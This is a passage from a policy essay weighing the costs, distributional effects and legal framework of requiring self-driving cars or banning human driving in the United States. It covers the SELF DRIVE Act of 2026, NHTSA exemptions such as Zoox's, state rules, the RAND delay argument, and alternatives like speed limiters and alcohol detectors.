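If self-driving equipment added $5,000 to the price of a car and nothing to its running costs, the requirement would be worthwhile if it saved 11,000 lives a year but not if it saved 5,000. But a self-driving car also needs software updates, sensor repairs and probably some remote staff. If these cost the owner $500 a year, they would use up nearly the whole benefit, even with 11,000 lives saved. Nobody yet sells a Level 4 car to the public, so the real cost is unknown.

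Counting only deaths understates the benefits of the requirement. NHTSA has estimated the total harm from American crashes in 2019 at nearly $1.4 trillion, including pain and lost quality of life, and deaths accounted for less than a third of that. If self-driving cars reduced injuries by the same proportion as deaths, the break-even cost would roughly triple.

Most of the value of the time that drivers would save does little to justify requiring self-driving cars, because people who value that time highly will buy one anyway. A requirement mainly affects people who would not, and they presumably value the time less or enjoy driving more.

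A ban late in the transition needs its own calculation. Suppose 29 million human-driven vehicles remain and replacing them would save 1,000 lives a year. The break-even cost is about $470 a year per remaining vehicle. If the average owner would pay $500 a year to keep driving, the ban would cost more than the value of the lives saved, even if the new cars cost nothing extra.

An immediate ban would be far more expensive than ending new sales. If the average vehicle is worth $10,000, it would destroy up to $2.9 trillion of property, although owners could recover some of that through exports and scrap. Saving 11,000 to 23,000 lives a year would be worth $150 billion to $315 billion annually, so the benefits would take 9 to 19 years to cover the loss. Compensating owners would shift the loss to taxpayers without reducing it. A sales ban would avoid most of the loss by letting people use their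 cars until they wear out.

### Who would bear the cost

Poorer households mostly buy used cars, so a ban on new sales would reach them last, but it would also shrink the supply of cheap cars and raise their price. Smith and Wansley note that, for a while, buying and driving an old car may cost less than travelling the same distance by robotaxi. At $1 a mile, travelling 12,000 miles a year by robotaxi would cost $12,000. But poor people without a car could gain from robotaxis, since they could pay by the trip instead of buying a car.

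A requirement that raised prices could make roads less safe at first if people kept their old cars longer. Republicans have made this argument about fuel economy rules. Brett Guthrie chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which is responsible for car safety. He said in the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds Trump Administration Efforts to Reduce Vehicle Costs* that high prices had kept buyers from "newer, safer vehicles". The committee expects looser fuel economy rules to cut the average price by $1,300. The size of the effect is open to dispute, but the same logic would apply to a rule that added several thousand dollars to the price of a car.

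Rural car owners would probably pay more and wait longer for robotaxis, which would have to travel further between customers. They would also gain much in safety if the cars worked, since rural roads have a higher death rate. Requiring self-driving cars before they could handle those roads would bring the extra expense and longer waits without the safety benefit.

Small carmakers would struggle because much of the cost of self-driving software is the same however many cars a company sells. If developing and testing the software cost $100 million, a company selling a million cars would add $100 to each, while one selling 2,000 would add $50,000. A small maker could license software from a larger one, but would then depend on a competitor. A sports car maker would have a worse problem, because its customers buy its cars for the experience of driving them.

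People who do not own cars could also pay more. Smith and Wansley note that if Uber and Lyft raise fares too much, many travelers can drive, take a taxi or use public transport. If robotaxis put these alternatives out of business, a dominant company could charge more. A ban on human driving would remove one of the alternatives by law. Smith and Wansley propose keeping the market open to new companies, forbidding contracts that lock riders in, and requiring transparent fares that do not depend on who the rider is.

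### Federal rules written for human drivers

The objection that regulation delays self-driving cars starts with the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which set requirements for parts such as brakes, mirrors and lights. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles comply, and NHTSA can order a recall of those that don't. European authorities instead check a design before it goes on sale, although Smith and Wansley say people often overstate the difference.

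Several of the standards assume a human driver and require equipment, such as a brake pedal and rear-view mirrors, that is useless in a car nobody can drive. NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for such cars in June 2026, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The cars would still have to meet the current standard for stopping performance. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the standards do not strictly require a steering wheel but refer to one indirectly.

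These rules have not stopped Waymo, because it adds sensors and software to conventional cars that keep their pedals and steering wheels. The rules are an obstacle for companies that design a vehicle from scratch, though these companies can ask NHTSA for an exemption by showing that their vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies.

On 29 July 2026 Amazon's Zoox became the first robotaxi company to win one for a commercial service. Its carriage-like vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) gives the terms:

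- Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years, and may not sell any to the public.
- It must report crashes and cases in which a vehicle stops where it should not.
- Its remote operators must work in the United States.
- It must publish maps of where the vehicles run.
- NHTSA can change the conditions or withdraw the exemption.

Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time, so the 2,500-vehicle limit leaves it room to grow. But Americans buy about that many new vehicles every hour and a half. Exempt vehicles therefore could not replace the national fleet, and a law requiring self-driving cars would need permanent standards that any company could meet.

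Individual exemptions also let officials influence which companies get ahead, a concern reflected in the Reason headline *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). General standards would reduce this problem.

Federal rules regulate the car's equipment in detail, but the more important gap for anyone considering a ban on human driving is that no federal standard tests how well the software drives. Morrison plans to fill this gap before President Trump's term ends by identifying "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. The US Department of Transportation also promises such standards in the national strategy it published on 3 September, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. The strategy would also modernize old rules, expand commercial use and make it easier for the vehicles to cross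 state lines.

Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. Clear tests would help small companies, which don't have the money to guess what the regulator wants. But developers could tune their software to pass a published test, and no fixed set of tests could cover every situation a car could face on the road. A test with one broken traffic signal, for example, would not have revealed what happened in the San Francisco power cut.

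### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The main bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would not require anyone to use a self-driving car. Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it in February 2026. Congress failed to pass earlier versions from 2017 and 2021, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The bill's full text appears in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

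A company would need a "safety case" before selling or deploying a self-driving car. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car does not present an unreasonable risk. It would have to describe the car's sensors, backup systems and approved operating area, and explain how the company had looked for hazards and decided what level of performance was good enough. The company would also have to show that the car can:

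- recognize when it is leaving its approved conditions, and respond appropriately;
- detect pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars;
- respond to emergency vehicles and school buses;
- bring itself to a safe stop;
- obey state and local traffic law.

It would need a cybersecurity plan too.

NHTSA could obtain the safety case on request, but it would not have to approve it before the car went on sale. The bill also leaves "unreasonable risk" undefined and does not require the car to be safer than a human driver. A separate bill on self-driving trucks is stricter and would require manufacturers to show that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). A government that meant to ban human driving would need at least that standard, since people could no longer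 choose to drive themselves.

Federal standards could no longer require manual controls in a car that always drives itself, as long as passengers could tell it to stop safely and then get out. This would help a company like Zoox more than a larger number of exemptions would. Another provision would let carmakers disable the steering wheel or pedals in dual-mode cars while the software is driving.

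The bill would also create a national database of crashes. Companies would have to report any crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, led to a tow or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The rule would apply if the software had been driving at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies would report their total mileage each quarter.

The bill's mileage requirement would provide some of the missing data that has made every company except Waymo so hard to assess. But companies would not have to report mileage by place, as Teoh and colleagues wanted. The requirement would also expire after five years, perhaps just as several companies had driven far enough for their death rates to be meaningful. The database would replace the current federal reporting order for self-driving cars.

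States could not ban the sale or deployment of a self-driving car that had a safety case, or demand their own reports on crashes that the database covers. They would keep control of traffic law, registration, inspections, insurance and congestion, and people could still sue after a crash. The boundary between a traffic law and a ban is not very clear. If a state required a human in every robotaxi, the state could call the rule a traffic law, the company could call it a partial ban, and a court would probably have to decide. Nothing in the text would stop a state from restricting human drivers.

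The bill has made little progress. Bill Sponsor records a 12–11 House subcommittee vote on 10 February. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no amid concerns about state powers and insufficient data, though she still expected both parties to agree on a law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). An industry group representing Waymo had pushed for the bill and unions had opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

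In May the full committee advanced a broader car safety bill, listed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026), but Peters and colleagues report that it contained no major provisions on self-driving cars. As of June, the committee's leaders still hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to a large highway funding bill. Congress has since extended existing highway programmes only until 11 December 2026, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). If the SELF DRIVE Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

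### Different rules in different states

Without a federal law, states decide whether and how driverless cars may operate. California wrote special rules for robotaxis, while Arizona applied its existing rules for Uber and Lyft, according to Smith and Wansley. Texas long had light rules but has a new law meant to create safety guidelines, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That report mentions a Waymo seen in March trying to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane. Illinois lawmakers could revisit a bill just to test the vehicles, according to Malevska's *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated* (2026).

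Differences between state rules add costs for companies, especially small ones that must learn each state's requirements, but letting states set their own rules is also useful. People outside Waymo can measure how much its cars drive empty only because of California's mileage reports, and California could take Waymo off its freeways without waiting for a federal recall. A single national rule would be cheaper to follow, but if it were too weak, states would have less power to correct it.

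### Whether delay costs lives

If self-driving cars are safer, every year without them means deaths they could have prevented. The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation. They modelled American road deaths if self-driving cars were allowed once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The model assumed that the cars would keep improving after their introduction.

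Over the long run, the 10% rule saved more lives in every scenario Kalra and Groves tried, in some cases more than half a million. Waiting for nearly perfect cars meant more years of human driving, and the better cars that came later did not save enough lives to make up for the additional deaths in those years.

A simple calculation shows why the numbers get so large. Suppose self-driving cars will eventually save 11,000 to 23,000 lives a year, and a rule delays the whole transition by one year. The total loss over all the years equals one full year of the final benefit, or 11,000 to 23,000 lives.

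The immediate effect is far smaller. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, over which human drivers would cause about two deaths. Even if its cars are 80% safer, suspending them all for a year would lead to fewer than two additional deaths and perhaps 40 more crashes with serious injuries. The larger figure is right only if a delay today also delays all later expansion. A rule that holds a company back by six months might delay every later stage by as much, or the company might catch up within a year.

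It is also hard to know when a car is 10% safer, because demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take roughly 20 billion miles of driving. A regulator using the RAND rule would have to rely on injury rates, simulations and the company's own safety case. This is a serious problem for a new company with a short record, but it hardly matters for Waymo's cars on city streets because their reduction in serious crashes is so large.

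Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls lawyers who profit from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Trial lawyers do have a financial interest, and they supported the Iowa bills to restrict driverless cars. But the threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to be careful, particularly while no federal standard covers their software.

The usual reply to the RAND argument is that weak oversight can cause delay too. Cruise, for example, closed the year after it failed to tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In July 2026 Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. Zoox then recalled its whole fleet because the cars might not detect heavy smoke. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that traffic jams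 on the Fourth of July and failures during power cuts have brought more public scrutiny in San Francisco.

Both sides make claims about time, so the same arithmetic applies to each. Suppose looser rules would bring the transition forward by one year but increase the chance of a scandal that set it back by five. They would save lives only if they raised that chance by less than 20 percentage points (0.20 × 5 = 1). Nobody knows the true numbers. I think the answer depends on the rule. Brake pedals do nothing for safety in a car that nobody can drive, so that requirement can be dropped with no loss. Crash and mileage reports take little time to produce, and without them a regulator could not tell a company like Waymo from one like Cruise.

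### Measures short of a ban

#### Self-driving-only lanes and zones

Reserving a lane or a city centre for self-driving cars would restrict human driving only there. No city has tried this with enough self-driving cars to measure the effect on deaths. A motorway lane would probably save few lives, since motorways are already among the safest roads. A zone in a busy centre would protect pedestrians better, but it could prevent deaths only inside the zone and might push traffic into neighbouring streets.

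#### Insurance and licences

Higher insurance requirements would restrict driving by making it more expensive. Many American states require only $25,000 of cover for injuring one person, less than 0.2% of the official value of a life. Smith and Wansley list minimums that reflect the true cost of injury as one of the well-known policies that politicians avoid, in a country where about 92% of households have a vehicle. Some states, including California, already require more cover from driverless operators than from ordinary drivers.

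The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that American laws making insurance compulsory led to more road deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. Higher premiums for dangerous drivers might do more to reduce deaths, by persuading some of them to stop driving. But about one in seven American drivers is uninsured, and higher premiums could lead more people to drive without insurance.

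Stricter licences would keep some people from driving and limit when others could drive. The best evidence is about teenagers. Many states stop new drivers from driving late at night or carrying several friends. Scott Masten and colleagues reported in 2011 that 16-year-olds had about 26% fewer fatal crashes in states with strong versions of these rules. But 18-year-olds had about 12% more, perhaps because they had less practice or had waited to start driving until the rules no longer applied to them. The net effect on deaths was much smaller than the effect among 16-year-olds.

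#### Ending new sales

A ban on selling new human-driven cars would restrict carmakers and buyers, and it would reduce deaths gradually as self-driving cars replaced the existing fleet. If a complete switch saves 11,000 to 23,000 lives a year, replacing half the vehicles in the first ten years would save roughly 5,500 to 11,500 a year by then, and replacing 80% in twenty years would save 8,800 to 18,400. All these figures are projections.

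#### Speed limiters

A speed limiter prevents a car from exceeding the local limit, which it identifies using a map or a camera that reads signs. Drivers would still make every other decision. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override it or switch it off.

Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated in 2005 that speed limiters drivers could not override would prevent 37% of fatal crashes in Britain. They predicted this from the relationship between speed and crashes, and the figure is probably too high for the United States today. Speeding was a factor in 29% of American road deaths in 2024, including some where drivers were under the limit but too fast for a wet road or a sharp bend, which a simple limiter would not prevent. Preventing even half of all speeding deaths would save more than 5,000 lives a year. Many new cars already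 have the camera and map that a limiter needs, so the extra equipment would be cheap.

#### Alcohol detection

Detectors built into a car could measure alcohol through the driver's breath or skin and prevent a drunk person from driving. Sober drivers would be unaffected unless the device made a mistake. IIHS estimated in 2020 that fitting detectors to every vehicle could save more than 9,000 lives a year. By the same break-even calculation, saving that many lives would justify spending about $430 per vehicle per year, or $5,800 over the vehicle's life, and a mass-produced sensor should cost far less.

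Real-world evidence also comes from the breath-testing locks that courts make convicted drunk drivers use. Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe found in 2016 that states requiring the locks for every offender had 15% fewer deaths in crashes involving alcohol. A detector in every car could also stop drunk drivers who have never been caught.

Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to require new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving, but the agency missed its November 2024 deadline. Accuracy is a serious problem. If Americans start their cars 700 million times a day, a detector that wrongly refused one sober driver in 10,000 would strand 70,000 people a day. The devices would also spread through the fleet as slowly as self-driving cars, because both come with new vehicles.

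#### Public transport

Better buses and trains would restrict nobody, though taxpayers would have to fund them. Travelling by bus or train is many times safer per mile than travelling by car, but it is hard to get enough people to switch. If 5% of driving moved to public transport and the death rate on the roads stayed the same, about 1,800 fewer Americans would die each year. Congress's September funding bill, however, cut federal investment in public transport by 20%, according to APTA. Smith and Wansley suggest that self-driving vehicles could replace little-used suburban and rural routes, which would let transport authorities concentrate on busy ones.

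#### How these measures would affect the case for a ban

Several of these measures would prevent some of the same deaths as a ban. Suppose alcohol detectors saved 9,000 lives a year, and self-driving cars would have prevented 80% of those deaths anyway. Switching to self-driving cars would then save 15,800 lives a year instead of 23,000, and the break-even cost would fall from about $1,090 to $750 per vehicle per year. Road pricing could also cut deaths if it reduced driving, though faster traffic might offset some of the gain.
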